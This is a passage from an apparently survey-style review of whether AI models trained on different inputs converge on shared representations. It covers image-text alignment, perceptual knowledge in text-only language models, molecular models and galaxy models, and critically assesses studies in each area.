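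Every exact linear relation among the first model's vectors must also hold among the second model's. This includes analogies, so if "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" in the first model, the same must be true in the second.

To test this, the researchers collected five to ten images for each of 746 concepts and compared image and text models on 15,455 analogies. For each analogy, they computed where the fourth concept should be and checked whether the correct concept was among the ten nearest to that point. Every text model passed this check in more than 75% of cases, while every image model passed in fewer than 45%.

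The test shows a real difference, but part of it comes from the choice of words. The analogies were designed for text, and the concepts include countries, cities and words such as "unreasonable", which are hard to show in a photograph. Gideoni and colleagues give this difficulty as the likely reason for the result, and they note that larger image models did slightly better.

Inferring from this result that no linear map exists is a weaker step. An analogy that holds in text but not in images rules out an exact linear map from text to images. Vision-language models need a map in the other direction, and the theorem allows one. Suppose an image model places king, queen, man and woman in four independent directions, with no analogy among them. A linear map can send these to any four text vectors, including four that form an analogy. More generally, if all the image vectors are linearly independent,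 the theorem guarantees an exact map to any text vectors. A standard ViT-B image model has 768 coordinates, enough for 746 concepts to be independent. Such a map could simply memorise these concepts and fail on new ones, so the held-out test is the more convincing of the two.

Another test compared models' cosine similarities on captioned photographs. The similarities typically differed by 0.05 between two text models and by about 0.17 between an image model and a text model. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that images and text have different similarity structures, so no distance-preserving map can link them. But by the same measure, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder differed by about 0.55 even though both were given images, probably because CLIP's image vectors are bunched together, which makes all their similarities high. The measure therefore depends on how spread out a model's vectors are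 as well as on which items the model treats as alike, which makes the comparison between images and text hard to interpret.

In their last experiment, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders of the same architecture. Versions whose encoders had a higher mutual nearest-neighbour score against the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks that test for common failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two reasoning benchmarks, the correlation was close to zero. These results are consistent with misalignment causing the failures, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that fixing the misalignment would reduce the failures.

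Gideoni and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version, *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, that their results falsify a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which sufficiently powerful models of different modalities converge to equivalent representations. The evidence counts against full equivalence in the models they tested. But Huh and colleagues had already said that unequal information prevents a complete match, and Gideoni and colleagues accept that weaker versions, with partial alignment, probably hold. They expect misalignment to persist at any scale because it comes from the data. This is more a prediction from the theory than an observation, since their largest system had 7 billion parameters.

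The answer also depends on what counts as equivalent. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform". If the transform can only be a rotation, a small difference in distances refutes the hypothesis, but if it can be any nonlinear function, almost any two informative representations count as equivalent.

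Changing how image and text models are trained might make them converge where scale alone doesn't. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the vector of one view of something from another view. The paper proves that image and text models of this kind converge up to a rotation if both treat the same states of the world as views of the same thing. The proof assumes one-to-one observations, unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, neither model trained directly on image-text pairs, but training the text model required knowing which texts described the same scene. That information came from captions grouped by image or from an automatic captioner, so it still depended on a person or another model having looked at the pictures. Without any image captioner, the alignment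 score on Wikipedia pictures was 0.060, compared with 0.107 when the captioner's texts were included.

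## What language models learn about colour, sound and touch from text

A text-only language model receives no pixels, sounds or pressure readings, so everything it represents about red, loud or rough things comes from words that people wrote. This makes it a good test of whether a system's world model depends on how it observes the world. Colour is convenient to study first because psychologists have mapped which colours look alike to people, and researchers can compare a model's vectors for colour words with that map.

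### Colour words and colour space

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named each of 330 colour chips with a single word. They located the chips in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look to people. The researchers placed each colour word at the average position of the chips that people had given that name, and used the 18 most common words, including red, grey, turquoise and maroon, for the comparison.

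They put each colour word into 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt" and averaged the resulting vectors for each of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They then applied RSA, scored with Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how often both spaces agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike. A $\tau$ of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree half the time. BERT's best layer reached 0.24, or agreement about 62% of the time, and ELECTRA's reached 0.23. When they shuffled the colour positions, no score differed reliably from zero.

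The agreement between BERT and CIELAB came from broad clusters of colours. In both, violet has purple, lavender and pink among its nearest neighbours and is far from olive, black and grey. Within the clusters, they did not consistently put the colours in the same order. Image and language models similarly agree more on broad categories than on fine distinctions. Larger versions of BERT matched CIELAB better than smaller ones, which scored only about 0.1.

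Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from the word vectors to CIELAB. For the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, the proportion of colour variation it explained was 0.74 to 0.78 higher than in a control in which they shuffled the chips' colours. This is weaker evidence than the margin suggests, partly because each chip's vector was an average of the vectors of the words people had used for it. A chip that most people called blue and some called purple therefore automatically lay between those two words. With only 18 words and many more coordinates, the map also has so much freedom that even random word vectors should predict held-out chips quite well. Simple counts of neighbouring words gave margins almost as large as the language models did, at 0.70 to 0.72. Huh and colleagues avoided linear regression in their colour study because it overfits easily with so few words and distorts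 distances.

Simple methods did fairly well on the RSA test too. The best word-count method scored 0.17, and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. So part of the colour layout is already present in the statistics of the text. By Li and colleagues' test, that part doesn't count as something the network learned.

Huh and colleagues obtained a similar layout without any words. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, each pair at most four pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. From these they computed the PMI of every two colours, the measure of co-occurrence in their theoretical argument. A standard algorithm then found the three-dimensional arrangement that best placed colours with high PMI close together. They made two further arrangements from text encoders' vectors for 20 colour words. After rotation, rescaling and, where it helped, reflection, all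 three looked roughly like CIELAB. The comparison is by eye, so it gives no score to compare with Abdou and colleagues' 0.24.

The result is still striking because the two kinds of co-occurrence have different causes. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours because shading changes gradually across a surface, while "red" and "orange" have similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences.

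A layout of this kind records that red looks more like orange than like blue, but not which light is red. Reflecting CIELAB so that red and green swap places leaves every straight-line distance unchanged. To name the colour of a pixel, even a text model with a perfect layout would need some link between words and pixels, such as a few labelled examples or a pattern of distances irregular enough to match the two in only one way. The layout is also no finer than the vocabulary. If everyone calls two slightly different colour chips "green", the word's vector can't separate them.

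### Similarity judgements in six modalities

Text contains one direct link between words and pixels. Web pages often give a colour's name next to its hex code, a six-character code for the amounts of red, green and blue. Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used these codes to ask GPT models how similar two colours are. They also asked for similarity judgements of pitch, loudness, consonants, taste and timbre, and the models' answers correlated with people's in all six cases. The colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel, and the pitch judgements reproduced a spiral that rises with pitch and lines up notes an octave apart, which sound alike.

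Marjieh and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. If one model can extract the information, it must be in the text, and a better model might extract more. This reasoning holds for a model trained only on text, but GPT-4, one of the models in the study, was also trained on images.

The inputs may also make the task easier than it sounds. A hex code is a measurement, so a model can reproduce some of the colour wheel by comparing numbers, and introductions to music theory explain octaves. The judgements are therefore good evidence that text contains the structure of human sensory similarity, but weaker evidence that a model inferred this structure from everyday descriptions of colours and sounds.

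### Ratings of thousands of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of concepts. It compared human ratings of 4,442 English words with ratings from four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

Seven of the rating scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. The comparison on these seven scales used 5,553 words. Six scales covered how strongly people experience a concept through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The last five covered actions with the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head. The table shows how many scales each model rated about as similarly to an individual person as two people did to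 each other.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 non-sensory | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 sensory | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 motor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The text-only models fell short of this standard on every sensory and motor scale, but their ratings still partly matched people's. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's median correlation with the average human rating was 0.35 on the sensory and motor scales and 0.64 on the others. GPT-4's medians were 0.57 and 0.77.

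Xu and colleagues also compared the distances between words. By this measure, the GPT models were only slightly less human-like on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but much less human-like on the motor scales. The two Google models did about equally badly on sensory and motor scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models do poorly on the motor scales because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Only the first explanation implies that more or better text would help.

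### Whether training on images brings models closer to people

Xu and colleagues' results appear to favour image training. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on the scales that people's ratings link to vision, and the strength of that link explained 70% of the variation in the improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. In the 2023 version, the correlation on the visual scale rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4.

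But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of that training in models whose details are secret. One of the largest increases, from 0.26 to 0.91, was on imageability, or how easily a word calls up a mental picture. GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 on the closely related scale of concreteness, so it may have misinterpreted the question about imageability. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4 in a supplementary test.

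A fairer test compares a language model with an image-trained version of the same model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder. In four matched pairs, the image-trained version scored 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher. People answered 86% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% correctly. Models did worst on the visual questions, but many of those required spatial reasoning, such as working out which way a 7 faces after a turn, rather than knowledge of how things look.

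Yang and colleagues also tested whether a sensory adjective's vector was closer to a synonym's than to an antonym's, for example whether "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". BERT was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for VisualBERT, its image-trained counterpart. Opposites occur in very similar sentences, so this test mostly exposes a weakness of vectors learned from word use, but image training did not correct it. Abdou and colleagues had also found no major difference in preliminary colour tests of VisualBERT and a video-trained model.

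Newer models give similar results. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings on the five sensory scales (colour, visual form, sound, touch, and taste or smell) and the correlation on the single motor scale (self-motion).

| Model | Accepts images | Sensory | Self-motion |
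|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The text-only Qwen3 8B came close to the best image-trained models on the sensory scales and did far better than its own image-trained relative. The two Llama models have the same observation channel but differ by 0.89, so size can matter more than the channel. Larger size brought no such benefit for ratings of self-motion, where several small models beat the largest ones. This weakens the idea that a missing body explains the motor deficit, since the small models have no body either.

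The best model averaged 0.76 across all 14 scales. Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling as about 0.89 in one place and about 0.78 in another, so it is unclear whether the best models match people.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a newer and more multimodal model. All the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. These comparisons give little reason to think that training on images reliably brings a model's answers about the senses closer to people's. However, they all test the models in words, so they could miss visual knowledge that a model uses only when it receives a picture.

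### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

A low rating score can mean that the model lacks the information or that the question doesn't elicit it. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. Before fine-tuning, the model's visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Across all the sensory and motor scales, its RSA with human ratings on the 1,572 evaluation words rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after fine-tuning.

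Training on Dutch words raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement on the motor scales also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. Ratings of one set of words can't have given the model information about how other things look or sound, so it probably had much of that information before this training. Some of the gain could come from the model learning a crude rule, such as giving physical objects high visual ratings.

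Chlapanis and colleagues found a related gap between answering a question about a sense and bringing the sense up unprompted. They gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind. People tend to mention feelings and inner states, while the models produced more verbal associations. The researchers compared how often people and models mentioned each kind of property for each word. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. A second experiment included concrete nouns, for which the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. The models, even those from different companies, resembled one another more than they resembled people.

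### Prompts to see and hear

If a text-only model has sensory knowledge that it doesn't normally use, a suitable prompt might bring it out. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave language models short cues to "see" or "hear" what a text describes, then compared the models' vectors with those of image and audio encoders. The cues increased the models' alignment with the encoders' vectors, though the models received only text.

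Suppose the text is "a spoon falls in a kitchen". If the model is cued to see the scene, it may describe a steel spoon on pale tiles. If it is cued to hear the scene, it may describe a clatter and an echo. Vectors computed from the first continuation will depend more on how kitchens look, and vectors from the second will depend more on how metal sounds. The model can do this only if it has learned from text which things usually occur together.

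The sensory cue adds no facts about the particular scene. Longer captions also raise alignment, but a caption written from the photograph can include the fact that the kitchen tiles are green. A text-only model can only generate a likely colour, and Wang and colleagues warn that sensory prompts may lead it to make up details. The higher alignment from the cue must therefore come from typical details or a change in emphasis, so it is evidence of the model's general knowledge.

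Language models aligned less closely with audio encoders than with image encoders. Wang and colleagues suggest that an audio encoder such as BEATs learns low-level patterns of frequency, rhythm and timbre, while the image encoder DINOv2 learns objects and scenes, which people have words for. They found much higher alignment with versions of BEATs that had been trained further on labelled sounds. But the labels are words, so this training had already pushed the encoders towards sorting sounds the way language does. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't show that hearing and text lead to the same categories independently.

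### Visual skills from text

Text can also prepare a model for images it will receive later. In over 100 controlled experiments, Han and colleagues (2025, *Learning to See Before Seeing*) varied the text used to train language models, then gave the models images and trained them on visual tasks. If two models receive the same visual training and one does better, the difference has to come from the text.

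Researchers have concluded that text gives a model two separable head starts, one in perception and one in reasoning about what it perceives. The head start in reasoning comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, grows steadily with more such data, and carries over to visual problems.

This is a different kind of sharing from the colour layout. Computer code contains very little information about what a mug looks like, but it may teach a model to track several objects and apply rules to them, which is useful whether the objects are represented as variables or pixels. Better visual reasoning is therefore not by itself evidence that a language model's concepts are arranged like those of an image model.

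### People born blind, and people who gain sight

Philosophers have long asked whether words can replace a missing sense. John Locke and David Hume doubted that a person born blind could acquire coherent knowledge of colour. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies against this view. Saysani and colleagues (2018) found that people born blind understand which colours are similar, and Kim and colleagues (2020) found that they understand a good deal about the colours of objects. But Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues (2019), in which blind participants found it much harder than sighted people to sort animals by colour.

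The findings are compatible if language conveys some facts about colour better than others. There are only a few relations among common colour words to learn, and people use those words regularly in everyday conversation. The colour of a particular animal is a separate fact, and sighted people have little reason to mention it when they can both see the animal. Text also tends to leave out such facts, a problem researchers call reporting bias. Abdou and colleagues cite Shwartz and Choi (2020), who found that language models could predict the colours of things to some extent but tended to over-generalise.

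A blind person is still a poor stand-in for a text-only model. Blind people handle objects, hear them and move among them, and touch reveals much of what sight does about shape and size. They also learn from far less language. Xu and colleagues estimate that the text used to train GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years to read. Models trained on that much text can learn roughly how colours relate to one another, but this doesn't show that blind people learn it the same way.

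In 1688, the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who knew a cube and a sphere by touch could, after gaining sight, tell which was which by looking. Huh and colleagues expect that such a person would fail at first but would soon be able to map what they see onto what they know by touch. They cite Held and colleagues (2011), who found that children treated for blindness from birth quickly learned to make the match.

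Shape affects both sight and touch, so the two senses could represent it in similar ways, but the newly sighted children's initial failure shows that they still had to learn which sights went with which feelings. Their quick learning afterwards is consistent with a common structure that needs only a few links. It doesn't prove one, because a child who watches an object while turning it in the hand gets a great many paired examples in a minute. A text-only model is like a child who has had none of these examples. It may have the right structure and still be unable to recognise anything in a photograph.

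### Whether text is an independent channel

People who could see, hear and touch wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from. When a model learns that violet resembles purple, it is drawing on descriptions by people who have seen and categorised both colours. A match between text and vision might therefore show only that the text reflects its writers' perception.

The colour studies fit this objection. CIELAB describes human perception rather than the physics of light, so a model that agrees with CIELAB agrees with how the writers of its training text see colour. If none of those writers could tell red from green, a text model of any size would presumably place the two words close together. Abdou and colleagues also found that the models' representations of warm colours, such as red and yellow, matched CIELAB better than those of cool colours. Gibson and colleagues (2017) had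 found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that the models pick up this difference in communication from text.

The way people use a colour word also affects how closely the models' representation of it matches human perception. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well, while words that more often modify a noun matched better. Plain statements of the form "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference. The models apparently learned how colours relate to each other from many indirect uses of the words, not just from explicit reports of what colour things are.

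The objection applies even more strongly to the rating studies. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers at first repeatedly included disclaimers that a language model has no body. The researchers therefore changed the question from how strongly "you" experience something to how strongly human beings do. A model can answer the new question using what people have written about their experience.

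The model might also have been trained on the human ratings, which are public. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other sets of ratings, but those were public too. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) tests simple word vectors instead of large language models, partly to avoid this contamination and the effects of image training. Memorisation can't explain everything, though, since GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have scored −0.08 on vision if it had memorised the ratings.

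The agreement between text models and human perception is weak evidence that the world forces different observers towards the same representation, because the models learned from text that people wrote. It is still good evidence that a system without senses can learn some of the same abstractions as a system with them, provided that people have put the relevant distinctions into words.

Huh and colleagues' pixel experiment comes closer to an independent check, since no one had to name the colours. But cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so human vision still influenced both the text and the images.

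## Scientific models given different measurements of molecules and galaxies

Language models inherit human perception from their training text because people wrote it. Comparisons between models in chemistry and astronomy involve less human influence, since a molecule's coordinates can come from a physical calculation and a galaxy's spectrum comes from an instrument. Scientists also have estimates of many properties of these objects, such as a molecule's energy or a galaxy's distance, so they can check whether models that agree with each other are also right.

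### One molecule as text, graph and coordinates

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon, one oxygen and six hydrogen atoms. Its string in SMILES, the most common text notation for molecules, is CCO, which lists the atoms along the chain and leaves the hydrogens implicit. Dimethyl ether has the same nine atoms, but its oxygen sits between the carbons, so its string is COC.

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes a SMILES string as a molecular graph written out in a line. In the graph, atoms are points and bonds are lines between them, so bonded atoms are always next to each other, but they can be far apart in the string. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, is written C1CCCCC1, where the two 1s indicate a bond between the first carbon and the last.

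A list of 3D coordinates gives the element and position of every atom but not the bonds, which a model has to infer from the distances between atoms. Rotating the molecule changes the coordinates even though the molecule is the same. Strings and graphs include the bonds but leave out the exact shape. Butane, a chain of four carbons, can stretch out or fold, and its string is CCCC either way. Its energy depends on its shape, so no model can work out the exact energy of a folded butane molecule from the string alone.

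### Fifty-nine models and five data sets

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison of such models. It lists 59 models and compares the vectors from each one's last internal layer. Of these, 34 are interatomic potentials, which predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms from 3D coordinates. The others read SMILES or a similar notation called SELFIES, protein sequences, protein structures, or ordinary text. The count of 59 somewhat overstates the variety, because many of the 34 are versions of a few architectures, three general language models are each counted three times with different prompts, and one entry is a random baseline.

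| Data set | Contents | Typical geometry |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Organic molecules with up to nine atoms besides hydrogen | Close to the lowest-energy shape |
| OMol25 | Larger molecules, including biological ones and metal complexes | Many higher-energy shapes |
| sAlex | Inorganic materials | At equilibrium |
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | At and far from equilibrium |
| RCSB | Proteins and other large biological molecules | Structures from experiments |

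Their main score, CKNNA, is the version of CKA that Huh and colleagues restricted to nearest neighbours. Let $\bar K_{ij}$ be the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in model A after centring, and let $\bar L_{ij}$ be the same for model B. Set $\alpha(i,j)$ to 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models, and to 0 otherwise. Then

$$S(K,L)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{S(K,L)}{\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}}.$$

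They used $k=25$ with 50,000 structures. They also calculated distance correlation, which compares all the pairwise distances in two representations, and information imbalance, which can differ depending on the direction of comparison:

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\times\big(\text{average rank in } B \text{ of an item's nearest neighbour in } A\big).$$

If two models A and B are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the imbalance $\Delta(A\to B)$ is about 1. If A contains everything B contains, $\Delta(A\to B)$ is close to 0. If a camera records shape and colour and a finger records only shape, the imbalance would be low from camera to finger and higher from finger to camera.

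The fourth measure estimates a representation's intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe its vectors. The estimates were about 5 for QM9 and between 8 and 10 for the other molecules and materials, and they varied fairly little among models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign of convergence, but it is weak evidence because representations of different things can have the same dimension, as maps of France and Brazil do.

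### Why strings and coordinates matched

On QM9, models with the same input type agreed most, but string models also agreed with coordinate models. MolFormer, which learned from SMILES strings, aligned particularly well with the Orb family of interatomic potentials. The cross-modal scores were higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between image and language models. Scores from different collections aren't strictly comparable, but the QM9 comparison used 25 neighbours out of 50,000 molecules, a much finer test than the ten out of 1,024 that Huh and colleagues used.

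The match depends on the choice of molecules. An undisturbed molecule settles into a shape in which the forces on its atoms balance, and QM9 contains small molecules close to such shapes. In these shapes, the length of a bond depends mostly on which atoms it joins, and the angles between bonds are fairly predictable. A chemist can therefore reconstruct the coordinates quite closely from the string, and recover the string from the coordinates. The two channels contain nearly the same information, so the information cap is high.

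This correspondence might not hold on a different data set. Suppose the set contained 100 snapshots of one butane molecule as it vibrates and folds. A string model would give all 100 the same vector, but a coordinate model could separate them by shape and energy. The agreement on QM9 therefore doesn't show that string models represent how molecules move. The comparison is also hard to extend to crystals, which have no direct equivalent of SMILES, as *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials* (2026) points out.

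Some of the agreement could come from atom counts alone. Both a string and a list of coordinates show how many atoms of each element a molecule has, so two models that did little more than count atoms would already give each molecule similar neighbours. Edamadaka and colleagues subtract the effect of composition when they score energy predictions, but their alignment scores still include it.

General language models given SMILES strings aligned with interatomic potentials about as well as the specialised string models did. When they were given atomic coordinates written out as text, their representations were close to noise. In one example, Qwen3 processed the list of element symbols as a malformed SMILES string. The coordinates contained more information about the molecule, but the model couldn't use it. Giving a system equal or better information is therefore not enough to make it share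 a representation with another system.

### Protein sequences and structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and coordinate models for small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues explain this by citing evidence that large sequence models implicitly learn which folds are possible. A protein's sequence largely determines its fold, so this is another case in which one type of measurement nearly determines the other.

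But these models are less independent than their inputs suggest. ESM3 and ProstT5 each appear in the comparison twice, once with sequences as input and once with structures, and both learned from both types of data. ProteinMPNN and ESM-IF1 take structures as input but are trained to predict the amino acid sequence, so their training rewards them for representing what a sequence model receives directly. The result is good evidence that sequence and structure models share information, but weaker evidence that they learned it independently.

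### Growing similarity to the best model

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested whether better interatomic potentials are more alike. They measured each model's error in predicting the energies of 1,000 structures from OMat24. The models had learned from calculations with different reference energies, so their raw predictions weren't comparable. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts energy from the number of atoms of each element. They subtracted the formula's values from the model's predictions, did the same for the true energies, and compared what remained.

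Models with lower energy error aligned more closely with the best model, UMA Medium. The same trend appeared within some model families. On QM9, the best model was a version of Orb V3, and better models were again more similar to it.

Measuring convergence toward the best model is partly circular. Suppose the best model's average energy error is 10 units. The predictions of a model with an error of 15 can differ from the best model's by at most 25 on average, while those of a model with an error of 100 must differ by at least 90. Good models' predictions must therefore be close to the best model's. Edamadaka and colleagues compared internal vectors instead of predictions, but the vectors came from the layer just before the output, so some of the trend may follow from this arithmetic. Shared training data may also explain some of the trend, since UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, as were many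 of the other models that do well on that dataset.

Comparing models with one another supports convergence without assuming that any one model is right. On OMat24, the weaker models disagreed among themselves and seemed to have learned different things, much as the weaker image models did in Huh and colleagues' study.

MACE-OFF, which was trained on small organic molecules, predicted energies on QM9 accurately, but its representations aligned weakly with those of Orb V3, UMA and other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its solution is less general, and they note that Orb V3 substantially outperforms it on a broader chemical benchmark. They may be right, but MACE-OFF's result also shows that a model can predict QM9's energies accurately without the representation that most other models use.

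### Agreement through shared ignorance

Most of the interatomic potentials were trained on inorganic materials, so the large molecules in OMol25 were outside their training data. UMA is an exception because its training data included OMol25. Nearly all the models predicted the energies of these molecules poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models collapsed onto a low-information representation that lacks the features needed to describe such molecules.

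Models can agree because they all miss the same information. Suppose that several models represent unfamiliar molecules only by which elements are present and in what proportions. They will all place ethanol and dimethyl ether at the same point, since both have the formula C₂H₆O, even though ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C. Adding another model with the same limitation would increase the number of models that agree, but it would not help distinguish the two molecules.

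A high alignment score alone doesn't show that two models share detailed and correct representations, so researchers also need to know how accurate the models are.

| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Shared knowledge is plausible (strong models on OMat24) | Different solutions to one task (MACE-OFF and Orb V3 on QM9) |
| High error | Shared ignorance (most models on OMol25) | Separate mistakes (weak models on OMat24) |

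The collapse is only partial. The estimated intrinsic dimension for OMol25 was about 10, as high as for OMat24, so the models still separate the molecules in several ways. Compared with OMat24, the models agreed more on OMol25 by distance correlation and information imbalance but less by CKNNA, which is stricter. If a molecule's nearest neighbour in one model ranks 100th among 50,000 in another, it contributes 0.004 to information imbalance, which is near-perfect agreement. With CKNNA at $k=25$, it is a miss because it falls outside the 25 nearest neighbours. So the models seem to share a rough arrangement of the unfamiliar molecules but not its fine detail.

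### Training data and architecture

On familiar materials, training data affected a model's representation more than architecture did. For example, eSEN and EquiformerV2 have different architectures, but versions of the two trained on OMat24 had more similar representations than two versions of eSEN trained on different data. The representations of MACE-OFF, trained on molecules, and MACE-MP, trained on materials, diverged despite the models' very similar architectures.

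When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged all the models in a tree by similarity, MACE-OFF was closer to the string models than to most other coordinate models. Like the string models, MACE-OFF was trained on small molecules, so in this case the subject the models learned about mattered more than their input format.

On the unfamiliar molecules of OMol25, the pattern reversed and models with the same architecture clustered together. A plausible explanation is that training determines what a model does with familiar inputs, while its response to unfamiliar ones depends more on the assumptions in its design.

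Training can also bring models with different architectures into alignment. Some architectures guarantee that rotating a molecule leaves its predicted energy unchanged. Orb V3's does not, but some versions were trained with a penalty for predictions that changed under rotation. Those versions aligned strongly with the architectures that have the guarantee, while versions trained without the penalty aligned weakly.

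*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) likewise finds differences in how these models organise chemical space. Models trained further on new data kept strong traces of their original training. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show that these models share a universal representation of matter. Edamadaka and colleagues themselves say that current materials models are limited by their data and don't yet generalise across all kinds of matter.

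### Galaxies seen by different instruments

Astronomers often observe the same galaxy with several instruments, so the observations are easy to pair. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used galaxies with data from both Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on the Subaru telescope, and one of three other sources.

| Source | What it records | Galaxies shared with HSC |
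|---|---|---|
| DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys | Visible-light images from the ground, slightly blurrier than HSC's | 102,000 |
| James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) | Infrared images from space, including stars hidden by dust | 1,670 |
| Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) | Spectra, which give brightness at each wavelength but no picture | 18,600 |

They tested eleven families of models without further training. Nine had learned mainly from everyday images, video or text: the image classifiers ViT and ConvNeXtv2; the self-supervised models DINOv3, I-JEPA, V-JEPA and ViT-MAE; and CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, which combine images with language. The other two were AstroPTv2, which had learned from galaxy images, and Specformer, which had learned from galaxy spectra. They measured alignment with the mutual nearest-neighbour score at $k=10$ and with CKA, and corrected both for chance using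 Gröger and colleagues' method.

In the comparisons between HSC and the other two image sources, the same network received both pictures of a galaxy. These comparisons test whether a model gives similar descriptions of a galaxy seen by two instruments. Only the comparison with DESI spectra tests whether separately trained systems agree, because Specformer produced the vectors for the spectra and an image model produced those for the pictures.

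Larger models tended to align better, but not consistently. Borrell and colleagues compared models of increasing size within each family and across instruments. The nearest-neighbour score rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons, while CKA showed no significant trend.

DINOv3 accounted for many of the exceptions. Its score rose in only 9 of 27 comparisons, while the other families' scores rose in 51 of 69. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate one very large model. The larger of these were more like this teacher but less like models from other families, even though their estimates of galaxy properties were as good or better. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their later tests, so those results exclude the main counterexample. PaliGemma also departed from the trend. Its larger versions have a bigger language model but the same image encoder, and they were no better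 at estimating galaxy properties. The total number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to convergence unless one also knows where the parameters are and what the model learned to do.

### Neighbours and physical properties

Borrell and colleagues checked the models against astronomers' estimates of galaxy properties. They trained linear readouts on the models' vectors for 45,000 galaxies to predict three properties. Redshift measures how much a galaxy's light has stretched on its way to Earth, which indicates its distance. Stellar mass is the total mass of its stars, and specific star formation rate is how fast it forms new stars relative to that mass. Larger models generally gave better predictions, even though most of them had learned little about galaxies.

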